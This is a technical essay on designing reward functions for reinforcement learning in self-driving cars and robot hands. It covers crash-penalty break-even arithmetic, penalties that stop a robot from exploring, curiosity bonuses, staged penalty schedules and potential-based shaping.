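Some preferences can't be expressed by any set of weights. Suppose a brisk driving policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a slow one scores 0 and 10, and a moderate one scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate policy always scores 4 overall, and the better of the other two scores at least 5. A passenger who prefers the moderate ride therefore can't get it by adjusting the weights, even though neither alternative is better on both speed and comfort. Pathare and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that some weighting would select, and training on weighted sums aims only at these.

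Sums are also too simple a measure of progress. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but a commuter would much prefer the second.

Adding terms together also causes problems when success requires several things at once, such as reaching the destination and not hitting anyone, because a surplus of one can make up for a lack of the other. Multiplying them prevents this. Distelzweig and colleagues score each drive by multiplying three yes-or-no results (no at-fault collision, stayed on the road, reached the goal) by a weighted sum for comfort, alignment and centring. An at-fault collision makes the score zero, however smooth the ride was. A car that never moves also scores zero because it doesn't reach the goal, so the score can compare cars that must drive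 but cannot help decide whether a car should drive at all.

Some training rewards multiply too. In *CaRL* (2025), the only source of reward is the share of the route completed, and milder violations such as speeding shrink it by a factor. Increasing the number of samples per training update from 256 to 1,024 drastically improved learning with this reward, but not with a commonly used reward that sums many terms. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by six factors, including one for comfort that never falls below 0.5. Bad driving then earns less than good driving, but the factors cannot make progress worth less than standing still. This helps a car learn to move, but a crash then needs a penalty outside the product. *Beyond Policy Support* uses a separate rule to score stretches of driving that include a collision, and subtracts further penalties for near misses.

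### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a finished reward, most of which need no training run. They applied the checks to 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of these in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors.

1. Look for shaping, and for an argument that it is safe. The 13 papers with shaping included 8 of the 10 examined in detail. None of those 8 separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee of its safety.
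2. Pick two drives that everybody would rank the same way, and compute the return of each. The better drive should have the higher return.
3. Work out how often the car could crash before staying parked would earn more than driving. Compare this with the risk that people accept.
4. If a trained policy keeps doing something undesirable, compute the return of such a drive, then of the same drive with the bad conduct edited out. A higher return for the original points to a loophole.
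5. List the outcomes that people care about and look for any that the reward omits. Passenger comfort is a likely candidate: *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the simulator CARLA, lists 13 studies with a speed penalty and only 4 with a jerk penalty.
6. Look for outcomes that the reward counts twice. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car. Abouelazm and colleagues left following distance out of their comfort term for this reason, because their risk term already included it.
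7. Ask how the designer arrived at the weights, and be suspicious if the aim was to make training succeed.
8. Write down the whole problem, including the discount rate, the length of a time step and the events that end an attempt. Only one of the 10 papers had done so.

A failure on checks 1 to 4 means the reward is flawed, while a failure on checks 5 to 8 is a warning to look further. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the checks are manual and hard to apply to a task as complex as driving, where nobody can examine every situation in which a reward might encourage bad conduct. It suggests using software that generates dangerous traffic scenes as a first step towards automatic checking. Such software would help with finding loopholes, but checks 2 and 3 need only a few lines of arithmetic.

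### A crash halfway, or a parked car

For check 2, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They added up each car's rewards without discounting. They could make this comparison for nine of the 10 reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

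The reward published with CARLA in 2017 scores a crash above staying parked. It gives one point per metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route gets about 500 points. Knox and colleagues estimate that the penalties for total collision damage and for leaving the lane add up to barely 2 points. A parked car gets zero. Another reward also scored the crash higher, but because it penalised the parked car so heavily for missing its target speed. The parked car got −3,711 and the crash got +175.

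Small penalties that accumulate over time are easy to overlook. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may drive into it once the penalties for waiting exceed the penalty for crashing, and they removed the penalty for running out of time. Their reward still subtracts 0.125 at every step the car stands still, because it is below its desired speed. Two hundred such steps subtract 25 points, as much as a collision at very low speed. The "cautious" driver of Distelzweig and colleagues loses 0.1 for every tenth of a second that its time to collision is under 8 seconds. Four seconds of this add up to the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s, and a crash removes the car from the simulation, which stops the penalties. In practice the cautious cars kept large gaps and gave way at intersections, so the policy had not learned to crash to end the penalties.

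### How many kilometres per crash

Rewards that rank outcomes in the right order can still favor unsafe driving. In Knox's example, arriving earns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 4 points per trip, which is more than a parked car earns.

Check 3 finds the point where the two are equal, which Knox and colleagues call the *indifference point*. If p is the share of trips that succeed, then at that point

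p × return of a successful trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash = return of staying parked

Each crash then goes with p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip before the crash itself:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose progress over a 10-kilometre trip earns 1 in total, parking earns 0 and a crash subtracts 10. A crash halfway then returns 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, and the equation gives 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the failed trip adds 5, so driving breaks even with parking at one crash per 100 kilometres.

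With a crash penalty of C in place of 10, p/(1 − p) equals C − 0.5, and the two halves cancel:

km per crash = C × trip length

On one-kilometre trips, the same penalty of 10 would cancel out the progress reward at one crash every 10 kilometres. Scaling progress to 1 per trip therefore makes the safety required of the car depend on the length of the route. Giving a fixed reward per kilometre avoids this.

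Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. Holding the robot to that standard on the 10-kilometre trip requires a crash penalty of 200. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of that age crashes about once every 75,000 kilometres, and matching that requires a penalty of 7,500. Matching drivers in their fifties, the safest age group in the data, would require a higher penalty still. Some training software clips rewards to a narrow range, which Knox warns can cancel the effect of a large penalty without anyone noticing.

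None of the nine rewards in the survey required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Seven had already failed by ranking the crash above parking. The stricter of the other two broke even at about one crash per kilometre, even though it subtracts about 2,300 points for a typical crash. (The paper's appendix gives the crash a return of −516, which omits the speed-dependent part, but its final figure of 1.02 kilometres uses the correct value.) The break-even crash rate is so high because each trip is only 40 metres long and the parked car loses 120 points for waiting. The remaining reward, for crossing an intersection, broke even at one crash per 110 metres. That is only five successful crossings for each crash, which no one would accept from a human driver, even though people also crash more often per kilometre at intersections.

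### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

The gap remains in more recent rewards. The table applies the same test to them, with parking valued at 0. It counts only arrival and the crash for the rewards in points, and also includes running costs for the truck.

| Reward | Arrival | Crash | Driving per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | −50 at top speed | about 1.5 trips |
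| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025 | 25 | −10 (vehicle), −15 (pedestrian or cyclist) | 0.9 or 1.1 trips |
| Rowe and colleagues, 2026, careful setting | 1 | −4 at 10 m/s | 4.5 trips |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, 2026, cautious setting | 1 | −4 at 10 m/s | 4.5 trips |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2024, true prices | €2.78 | −€1,000 | 4,700 km |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2024, revenue × 36 | €100 | −€1,000 | 24 km |

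Rowe and colleagues simulate drives of up to 20 seconds, so 4.5 trips at 10 m/s cover at most 0.9 kilometres. This is no stricter than the best reward in the older survey. Abouelazm and colleagues cite that survey as a motivation for their work, yet in their reward one arrival roughly offsets one crash. In their densest traffic, the trained car crashed on 39% of its runs and arrived on 48%. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but its reward for arriving is still larger than the penalty for either kind of collision. Because it uses a safe-learning method, it may not rely on its reward alone.

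In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a car earns 0.25 for each waypoint and loses at most 2 for a collision at 10 m/s, so reaching eight waypoints is enough to offset the crash. The low penalties are partly deliberate, because the researchers draw each car's penalty at random to fill the simulation with different kinds of drivers, including reckless ones.

The truck is the only case in the table with a demanding break-even rate, but when the researchers raised the revenue to make training work, they loosened that rate by a factor of about 200, to one crash per 24 kilometres. The resulting policy did better, with one crash or road departure about every 270 kilometres. A break-even rate shows how often a vehicle can crash before staying parked earns more than driving. It doesn't predict how often the trained policy will crash, because avoiding a crash always earns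 more than having one, so training keeps pushing the policy to avoid them. At the true prices, a truck that crashes every 270 kilometres would earn more by staying parked.

### The case for lenient penalties

Designers have a reason to keep penalties low. Every policy drives badly early in training, so under a strict penalty the car would score higher by staying parked. Training may then settle on never moving, a *local optimum*, meaning a policy that no small change improves although a very different one would score higher. By the formula, with 10-kilometre trips, a beginner that crashes once per kilometre scores higher by driving than by parking only if the penalty is below 0.1. With the penalty of 7,500 that matches a sober teenager's crash rate, driving would not score higher until the car could cover more than 75,000 kilometres between crashes.

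Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck in this way, but they reject a permanently lenient reward as the solution. A penalty that suits a beginner is far too low for a competent driver, and the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives, because it defines the task. They recommend setting the true crash penalty by the risk that people would accept on real roads, and putting the leniency into temporary shaping, which starts with a small penalty and raises it to the true value as the car improves. A better starting policy could also help. They tested neither remedy and list such an experiment as future work.

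## Why penalties can stop a robot from exploring

A robot hand penalized for hard contact can get stuck touching nothing, because it incurs the penalty from its first clumsy touch but earns the task reward only after it has acquired some skill.

### How a beginner learns to avoid contact

Suppose that a successful press earns 1, and that an untrained hand's clumsy touches each cost 1 and succeed once in 50 tries. A clumsy touch then returns 1/50 − 1 = −0.98 on average. Keeping still returns 0. A skilled press that builds up the force over half a second costs 0.24 under the impact formula, so it returns about 0.76. (These sums leave out discounting.)

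Training improves a policy by small adjustments. Let q be the share of attempts in which the hand touches the block. As long as the touches are clumsy, the average return is −0.98 × q, so training raises the return by lowering q. Once q reaches zero, the hand no longer touches the block, so learning a gentler touch doesn't change the return. Touching the block slightly more often, still clumsily, lowers it. To raise the return, the hand would have to touch the block more often and far more skilfully at the same time, which no small adjustment achieves. Doing nothing is therefore a local optimum, even though a skilled press would score 0.76 more.

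After 20 clumsy touches, the hand has lost 20 points to penalties, and there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them succeeded. Each touch it avoids after that gives it one less chance to discover the reward.

Lowering the penalty encourages a beginner to explore only if the penalty becomes very small. If the designer multiplies it by a weight w, a clumsy touch returns 0.02 − w on average, so a beginner gains from touching the block only if w is below 0.02. At such a weight, the penalty for even a one-step slam would be less than 0.1, against a task reward of 1. Under the impact formula, the slowest possible press has a penalty of about 0.09 before weighting, so pressing remains worthwhile up to a weight of about 11. For any weight between 0.02 and 11, the best policy presses the block, but a beginner scores higher by leaving it alone.

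Lach, Haschke and colleagues ran into this problem in *Zero-Shot Transfer of a Tactile-based Continuous Force Control Policy* while training a two-fingered gripper to close on an object and reach a set force without moving the object. At each time step, the gripper received a reward of up to 1 for the right force and a penalty of 1 if the object moved faster than a very low limit. An untrained gripper will probably push the object with one finger before it learns to control its grip. When the researchers trained with the full penalty and the full range of objects from the start, the policy learned to keep both fingers still, so it received no force reward and never moved an object. A policy trained without the motion penalty received the most force reward, partly because it kept squeezing while it pushed the object along.

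Phasing in the penalty solved the problem, but Lach and colleagues also phased in the variety of object sizes and positions. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure came from the penalty alone.

A robot can avoid penalties by ending an attempt early, as well as by keeping still. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an acceleration penalty on a simulated robot arm. A weight of 0.0001 cut average acceleration by up to 12% but hindered early learning. With a larger weight, the arm learned to collide with something immediately, because a collision ended the attempt and with it the penalties. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that in preliminary runs where a collision ended the attempt, a policy without the study's added safety term came to collide every time. The reward also subtracted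 a fixed penalty at every step, so an early collision may have been the ending with the smallest total penalty that the policy had found. The researchers regarded this as a failure to learn and instead let the arm pass through the obstacles, with a penalty for each step spent inside one.

### A wrong reward or a failed search

If a robot ends its training idle, it may earn more reward by idling than by doing the task, in which case the training worked and the reward is wrong. It is also possible that doing the task would earn more, but the robot never learned how to do it. A designer who assumes the reward is wrong and cuts the penalty may give up gentleness that the robot could have learned.

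Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, tells the two apart with what he calls the Optimization Verification test. His example is a helicopter controller, trained by reinforcement learning, whose engine-off landings are bumpier than a human pilot's. The designer scores both landings with the same reward. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks them correctly, and the learning algorithm is failing to find good landings. If it doesn't, the reward needs to be improved. The test works even if the pilot's landing isn't the best possible, as long as it is better than the controller's.

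For the robot hand, the baseline is doing nothing, which scores 0 and needs no training. To get a good attempt to compare with it, someone can program a slow press or steer the hand by remote control, and record the sensor readings. Both scores should include every penalty and use the same discounting and time limit as training, but leave out rewards added only to help the robot learn.

With a penalty weight of 1, the half-second press scores 0.76 and idling scores 0, so if the hand stays idle, the search has failed to find a better policy. With a weight of 5, the same press scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This reward is wrong because it ranks a good press below idling. Idling is still not the best policy, because a five-second press would score about 0.5, but that press is slower than anyone wanted. Above a weight of about 11, idling scores higher than every press.

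The test assumes that the simulator is accurate. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a lecture on the same helicopter problem, Ng first checks whether the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality. If it does, he concludes that the simulator is at fault.

Plotting a separate learning curve for each reward term also helps, particularly if the designer marks the known good attempt's score as a horizontal line on the plot of total reward.

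| | Task reward | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed search | Stays near zero | Shrinks to zero | Levels off below the good attempt |
| Wrong reward | May rise, then falls back | Shrinks to zero | Levels off above the good attempt |

The total reward rises in both cases, so learning looks successful to a designer who watches only the total. If the task reward rises and then falls while the total keeps improving, that is strong evidence that the reward is wrong, because the robot found out how to earn the task reward and then gave it up for a better score. If the task reward never rises, the curves for the separate terms can look the same in both cases, and the designer can tell the cases apart only by comparing with the good attempt.

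The experiments by Freitag and colleagues in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) seem to include both kinds of failure. They trained simulated robot arms on four manipulation tasks, with added reward terms for jerk, effort and smoothness. When these terms had a weight of 0.25, training on the full reward from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time. Learning the task first and adding the other terms later succeeded 97.6% of the time and raised the average total reward from 0.282 to 0.349. So better policies existed under the same reward, but training on it from the start did not find them. The paper describes such a failed run as one that "gets stuck in solely optimizing constraints".

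With a weight of 0.75, both methods ended near 0% success. One of them first trained policies on the task without any behaviour terms, so a lack of early exploration is less likely to explain the result. The reward itself may have favoured giving up the task. Scoring a successful attempt under that reward would show whether it did.

### The ordinary block and the fragile block

Huang and colleagues studied the problem in most detail, using a simulated Shadow Dexterous Hand and a real one. The real hand is prone to wear because tendons move its fingers. The first task was the 5-newton press, which had a reward of 1. The second used the fragile block, which breaks at an impact above 3 newtons. Breaking the block brought a penalty of 0.5 and ended the attempt, while a successful press brought a reward of 5.

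They compared the task reward alone, the task reward with the impact penalty, and three versions that also included *curiosity*, an extra reward for events that a learned model predicts badly. One version rewarded errors in predicting the hand's movements and touch readings, another used the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a similar existing method, and the last rewarded errors in predicting the penalty itself. Each version had five simulated training runs per task, each from a different random starting point, or seed.

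| Reward in training | Ordinary block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned quickly, with hard impacts | Failed |
| With impact penalty | Failed, avoided all contact | Better than task reward only |
| With penalty and curiosity about movement and touch | Failed | Slower than with curiosity about the penalty |
| With penalty and Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Failed | Failed |
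| With penalty and curiosity about the penalty | Learned as quickly as with task reward only, with low impacts | Learned most effectively |

On the ordinary block, the penalty alone prevented learning. On the fragile block, the hands without the penalty failed because they broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Breaking the block lowers the reward, which discourages contact and can prevent learning in the same way. If every touch ended in either a break or a success, touching would be worthwhile only if at least one touch in 11 succeeded.

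The penalty for breaking the block also gives the robot no information about how to avoid breaking it. Impacts of 1 newton and 2.5 newtons both leave the block whole, so they score the same. The impact penalty subtracts 0.12 for the first and 1.83 for the second, so training can favour softer contact before any press has succeeded. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of the task reward to the lack of such a signal. However, the two tasks are hard to compare because success on the fragile block earned five times as much. This makes the penalty smaller relative to the task reward, and so less likely to stop the robot from exploring.

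A penalty also helped a robot learn to play piano in *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025). Policies trained without a fingertip collision penalty spent a long time forcing the fingertips into the simulated piano, which the simulator's soft-body physics allowed. Policies trained with the penalty improved faster at first, but both versions reached the same level after about two million episodes. The penalty discouraged behavior that didn't lead to better playing. A robot learning to press a block, however, has to make clumsy contact before it can make skilled contact, so a penalty on clumsy contact discourages the only behavior that leads to the reward.

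### Curiosity about the penalty

An ordinary curiosity reward failed on the first block. According to *Achieving Gentle Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the web page for Huang and colleagues' project, the hand earned the reward by moving into interesting positions while avoiding contact. The remedy was to reward only surprise about penalties.

For this, Huang and colleagues trained five small neural networks to predict the impact penalty from the current state and action. Each network gives a mean and a variance for its prediction. The networks start from different random values and learn from different batches of experience, so they tend to disagree about situations the hand has rarely met. The method combines them into a single bell curve:

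mean = average of the five means

variance = average of the five variances + variance of the five means

Disagreement between the networks therefore widens the curve. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the curve's height at the penalty that occurred. It is high when the prediction was wrong or when the networks disagreed so much that the curve is low everywhere.

Rewarding surprise directly would make a violent slam worthwhile as long as it was unfamiliar enough. The bonus therefore includes a factor A, which is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. With p for the impact penalty, written as a negative number:

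bonus = A × (surprise − p) if p is below zero, otherwise 0

Adding the penalty itself gives the total effect of a touch:

p + bonus = A × surprise + (1 − A) × p

A surprise bonus replaces nearly all of the penalty for a soft touch, but very little of it for a slam. This rewards the hand for learning exactly what soft touches do, whereas for hard ones it only needs to learn that the penalty is high. Moving through empty air earns no bonus.

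The bonus also changes as the networks learn. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the height of a bell curve, so it falls below zero when the height exceeds 1. If the networks predict a penalty exactly, surprise is 0.92 with a standard deviation of 1 and −1.38 with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the published formula, a soft touch that has become familiar therefore reduces the reward.

The tolerance parameter sets the penalty at which A falls to one half. An impact of 2.5 newtons has a penalty of 1.83. If A follows the same S-shaped curve as the acceptability of impacts, a tolerance of 1.5 gives an A of 0.34 and leaves about two thirds of that penalty, while a tolerance of 3 gives an A of 0.91 and leaves hardly any. Huang and colleagues report that higher tolerance makes the task easier to learn but raises the average impact. They tried values from 1.5 to 3 on the ordinary block and from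 1 to 2 on the fragile one. They suggest that a designer could adjust the value during training.

The bonus does more than guide learning, because it cancels part of a penalty that the designer wanted. The formula does not restore that part once the hand has learned the task, so a designer who wants the original trade-off would have to remove the bonus and continue training.

The method keeps training stable in two ways. It gives the hand no bonus for the first 20,000 training steps, while the networks learn to make reasonable predictions. After that, it measures surprise against a copy of the networks that it updates only every 1,000 steps, so that the bonus doesn't shift constantly as the networks learn.

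Huang and colleagues also tested exploration without any task reward. With curiosity about movement and touch and no penalty, the hardest impact in an attempt was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty lowered this to between 0 and 5 newtons, whether the curiosity was about movement and touch or about the penalty itself. Curiosity about the penalty led the hands to touch the block often and gently, while curiosity about movement and touch led to little contact of any kind.

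On the real hand, the researchers used a foam block attached to a force sensor and ran each version with three seeds. They allowed only 25,000 training steps, so they made the learning rate ten times higher. The version with curiosity about the penalty learned to press the ordinary block and was the most consistent on the "fragile" one. The version with the task reward alone also pressed the ordinary block successfully, but hit it harder. The versions with the penalty alone or other kinds of curiosity didn't learn to press it. When the hand was trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or moved at random, it sometimes hit the block by accident, often with impacts above 5 newtons.

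### How far the result extends

All of these results come from one hand and one block. The real block was foam, and a high sensor reading counted as breaking it and ended the attempt. Huang and colleagues call their tasks relatively simple and suggest that curiosity about contact may have worked so well because pressing a block is almost entirely about contact. They added the penalty to the task reward without searching for a better weight, so their experiments don't show whether a different weight would have let the hand learn without curiosity.

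Four of the same researchers later worked on *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which used the same simulated hand, 5-newton task and penalty formula, but a different learning algorithm and no curiosity. The team tried ten penalty weights from 0 to 0.9, giving the rest of the weight to the task reward, and trained three seeds for each. Early in training, the policies learned either to do the task or to avoid the penalty, but not both. At very high penalty weights, they ended up doing nothing.

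By the end of training, however, weighted sums had done fairly well. Abdolmaleki and colleagues score each set of policies by the area it covers on a plot of task reward against penalty, where a perfect score is 20. A set in which every successful policy slammed the block in one step could cover at most about 15. The weighted-sum policies covered 16.2, so at least one of them must have pressed more gently. The avoidance trap therefore depends on the weight and the learning algorithm, and the complete failure that Huang and colleagues saw isn't inevitable for this task.

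The alternative method in the same paper limits how far each objective may change the policy in one update, instead of assigning weights to the rewards. It covered 16.4 on the block, only slightly more, but its lead was larger halfway through training, at 15.6 against 14.3. On a second task, turning a dial, it covered 15.4 against 14.4. The researchers also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the forces on its wrist low. With weighted sums, the arm learned one objective at a time, while with the alternative it improved on both from the start. Each real-robot result comes from a single training run.

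Other researchers have also used touch to guide exploration. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) added a reward based on touch signals and found significantly better performance on standard manipulation tasks, especially the harder ones. This reward encourages contact but doesn't favor gentle contact.

In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) describe the most similar recent method. They also train several networks to make predictions and reward the robot for going where the networks disagree, but they give extra weight to disagreement about touch. Their networks' predictions include a map of the forces across the fingertip, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted a single penalty. In simulation, with five seeds and no task reward, a gripper trained with this reward spent more of its time grasping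 the object. Without the touch component, it rarely interacted with the object, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues saw when they rewarded surprise about everything the hand could sense.

With four objects on the table, a gripper driven by curiosity about touch alone concentrated its grasps on roughly one of them. Adding curiosity about vision spread the grasps over about two. In a separate test on five tasks, that combination also did better than versions that reduced touch to a single total. This suggests that predicting one number, as Huang and colleagues did, discards information that could help the robot explore.

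Iten and colleagues did not include an impact penalty. They point out that curiosity about contact does not by itself keep forces safe, and they did not test fragile objects or a real robot. Their results support directing curiosity towards touch, but do not show whether curiosity about a penalty can teach a robot to be gentle on tasks harder than pressing a block.

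## Introducing penalties in stages and other ways to protect learning

If a good attempt outscores idling and the robot still idles, the designer can keep the final reward and change how the robot learns. The simplest way is to add the penalties only once the robot can do the task.

### The task first, the penalties later

Freitag and colleagues tested this idea on 17 simulated tasks. Their reward puts a weight of w on the style part and 1 − w on the task part, and training changes w in these steps:

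1. Set w to 0, so that only the task part counts. Calculate the style part at every step anyway, and store both numbers with the robot's experience.
2. Track a smoothed average of the task reward. Move on once it has levelled off, provided that it is more than 1.5 times what random actions earn. Without that condition, the switch could come at the very start, when the curve is flat because the robot has learned nothing yet.
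3. Raise w steadily from 0 to its target over 200,000 time steps.
4. Whenever training reuses stored experience, recompute the reward with the current w.

The last step needs an algorithm that can learn from old experience. The robot then keeps everything it recorded in the first stage, and any slam in those recordings gets a worse score than before.

The block-pressing hand shows one reason to raise the weight gradually. Suppose the task reward stays at 1 and only the weight on the impact penalty rises. A hand trained on the task alone slams the block and incurs a penalty of 4.99, so slamming beats idling only up to a weight of 0.2. A press spread over a quarter of a second has a penalty of 0.60 and beats idling up to a weight of about 1.7. If the weight jumps straight to 1, the hand can improve its return either by pressing more softly or by not pressing at all. With a slow increase, pressing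 always beats idling as long as the hand softens its press in time.

| Test | Final w | Full reward from the start | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks, success | 0.25 | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Four robot-arm tasks, success | 0.75 | near 0% | near 0% |
| Mobile robot, success | average of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Twelve control tasks, average task reward | 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.594 |

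These figures are averages over two learning algorithms, with three seeds each. Raising w also shrinks the task part, so going from 0.25 to 0.75 takes the style part from a third of the task part's weight to three times its weight.

The benefit of staged training varies by task. Almost all of the net gain in total reward on the four arm tasks comes from pulling a cube with a tool, where training on the full reward earned about zero. Staged training scored slightly lower on two of the other three. Among the control tasks, the largest gain was on spinning an object with a finger. With one of the algorithms, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.83, and the policy that scored 0.44 had not learned to spin the object at all. Staging seems to help most where the penalties had stopped the robot from discovering how to do the task.

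The mobile robot results are harder to interpret. The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, but at w = 0.5 it also earns about half a point for every step of smooth cruising at the preferred speed, so twenty extra steps are worth about as much as arriving. With one of the two algorithms, staging gave equal or better success but a slightly lower average reward, largely because the unstaged policy made smaller movements and took longer to arrive. Part of the improvement in success may reflect a reward that favors slower trips rather than a failure of unstaged training to find a better policy.

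Freitag and colleagues also had to keep the 10 points for arrival outside the staged formula. When they included those points in the formula, raising w to 0.5 cut the arrival reward to 5, and with one algorithm the robot scored higher by attending only to how it drove. Introducing penalties in stages cannot help if the final reward gives more weight to how the robot drives than to completing the task.

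### When to switch

The exact timing of the switch made little difference, as long as the first stage was long enough. On five of the tasks, Freitag and colleagues compared fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps with three automatic rules. Only the earliest switch did noticeably worse, and it still beat training on the full reward from the start.

Two of the automatic rules wait for the policy to pass a set threshold. In a swimming fish task, the policy never reached either threshold, so neither rule introduced the penalties, which is why those two rules had the highest task rewards. The rule based on levelling off avoids this problem and doesn't need a new threshold for each task.

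The speed of the increase in weight also made little difference. An immediate jump did about as well as a gradual rise, though longer rises tended to do slightly better. The danger suggested by the arithmetic in the hand example may therefore be uncommon, at least at w = 0.5 on these tasks.

### Schedules for walking robots

Designers of walking robots had used gradual penalties well before this comparison. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation and then ran the policy on the real machine. Low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural motion, and high ones gave a robot that stood still. They solved this by multiplying every term except the task's own by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes at each training iteration:

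next k = k^0.997

Because k is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it a little larger. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations and 0.9 after about 810, then slowly approaches 1. The same factor also scales the disturbances the robot has to withstand. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred iterations.

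Their finished policy followed speed commands more accurately than the best existing controller on the same robot and used less torque, averaging 8.2 newton-metres compared with 11.7. This comparison is good evidence for the policy as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

The walking reward from Bohlinger and Peters is a recent example of the same practice. It multiplies all 19 penalties by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 depending on the robot's performance. The same coefficient widens the range of robot bodies that the policy has to control, so the penalties increase as the bodies become harder to control.

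Bohlinger and Peters add a second safeguard, which stays in place after the penalties reach full strength. If the penalties at a step exceed the rewards, the step counts as zero, apart from a small bonus for staying up. The robot can therefore never gain by falling over early to escape negative rewards. The drawback is that once a step has reached zero, moving even more roughly doesn't lower the reward any further.

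### A curriculum that taught a truck to crawl

Pathare and colleagues introduced reward terms in stages for a simulated truck that had 500 seconds to cover 2.2 kilometres, and found no particular advantage. They added the terms in the opposite order, so the reward for arrival came last.

| Reward in training | Average speed | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: crashes and driver's wages | 11.4 m/s | 44.8% |
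| Stage 2: electricity added | 3.8 m/s | 10.4% |
| Stage 3: payment for arrival added | 3.0 m/s | 7.2% |
| All terms from the start | 2.1 m/s | 2.5% |

The figures average five trained policies, and the unstaged policies had the same total amount of training.

In the second stage, the truck lost much of what it had learned in the first, and the published prices suggest why. Excluding crashes and acceleration, driving costs 2.2 cents a second at 20 m/s and 1.4 cents at 2 m/s. With discounting at 1% a second, a full trip at 20 m/s costs €1.46, while driving at 2 m/s until time runs out costs €1.43. Slowing down was a reasonable response because that stage has no reward for arriving.

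By the third stage, the truck rarely received the new reward because it was averaging 3.8 m/s and needed to average 4.4 m/s to arrive in time.

Pathare and colleagues then divided the wage and electricity costs at each step by the distance covered in that step. By the same arithmetic, a second of driving now costs 0.7 cents at 2 m/s and 0.1 cents at 20 m/s, so speeding up reduces the cost immediately. Before the change, the main benefit of speeding up was a shorter trip, which came much later. Training could now find fast driving without stages, so they made little difference. The truck completed 73.5% of its trips with them and 73.25% without.

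The truck's learning algorithm also differs from those in Freitag and colleagues' study because it doesn't reuse stored experience. Neither study varies the order of the stages with everything else fixed. The truck's results are weak evidence against teaching the task first, since its curriculum never taught the task first.

### Hints that cancel out

Another approach is to guide the robot with the potential-based hints of Ng and colleagues, which leave the best policy unchanged. With Φ for a state's potential, the reward added at every step is:

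γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount rate used in training. To see why the additions cancel, take an attempt of three steps, with potentials Φ₀ to Φ₃, and discount each addition as training does:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ₀ remains. That term depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

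The cancellation also prevents a robot from collecting hints by going in circles. In a well-known case from 1998, a simulated bicycle that earned reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward repeatedly.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, emphasises the condition that the potential must be zero when an attempt ends. Suppose the hand's potential is 0 far from the block and 0.5 beside it. If breaking the fragile block ends the attempt and the designer leaves the potential at 0.5, the hand keeps a bonus for having broken something nearby. Setting the final potential to zero removes that bonus.

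A style term can't have this form, because it has to change which policy is best. Penalizing the plain rise in force, which treats a slam and a slow press equally, fails for this reason. As long as the force never drops, subtracting its rise is the same as using minus the force as the potential, with no discounting.

One attempt to get around this restriction was a 2015 method for turning any reward into a potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), it was later shown that this method can change the best policy. One remedy is to fade out the added reward before training ends. This suits a reward that only guides learning, but a term that encodes a preferred style has to remain.

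### What the hints can and cannot cure

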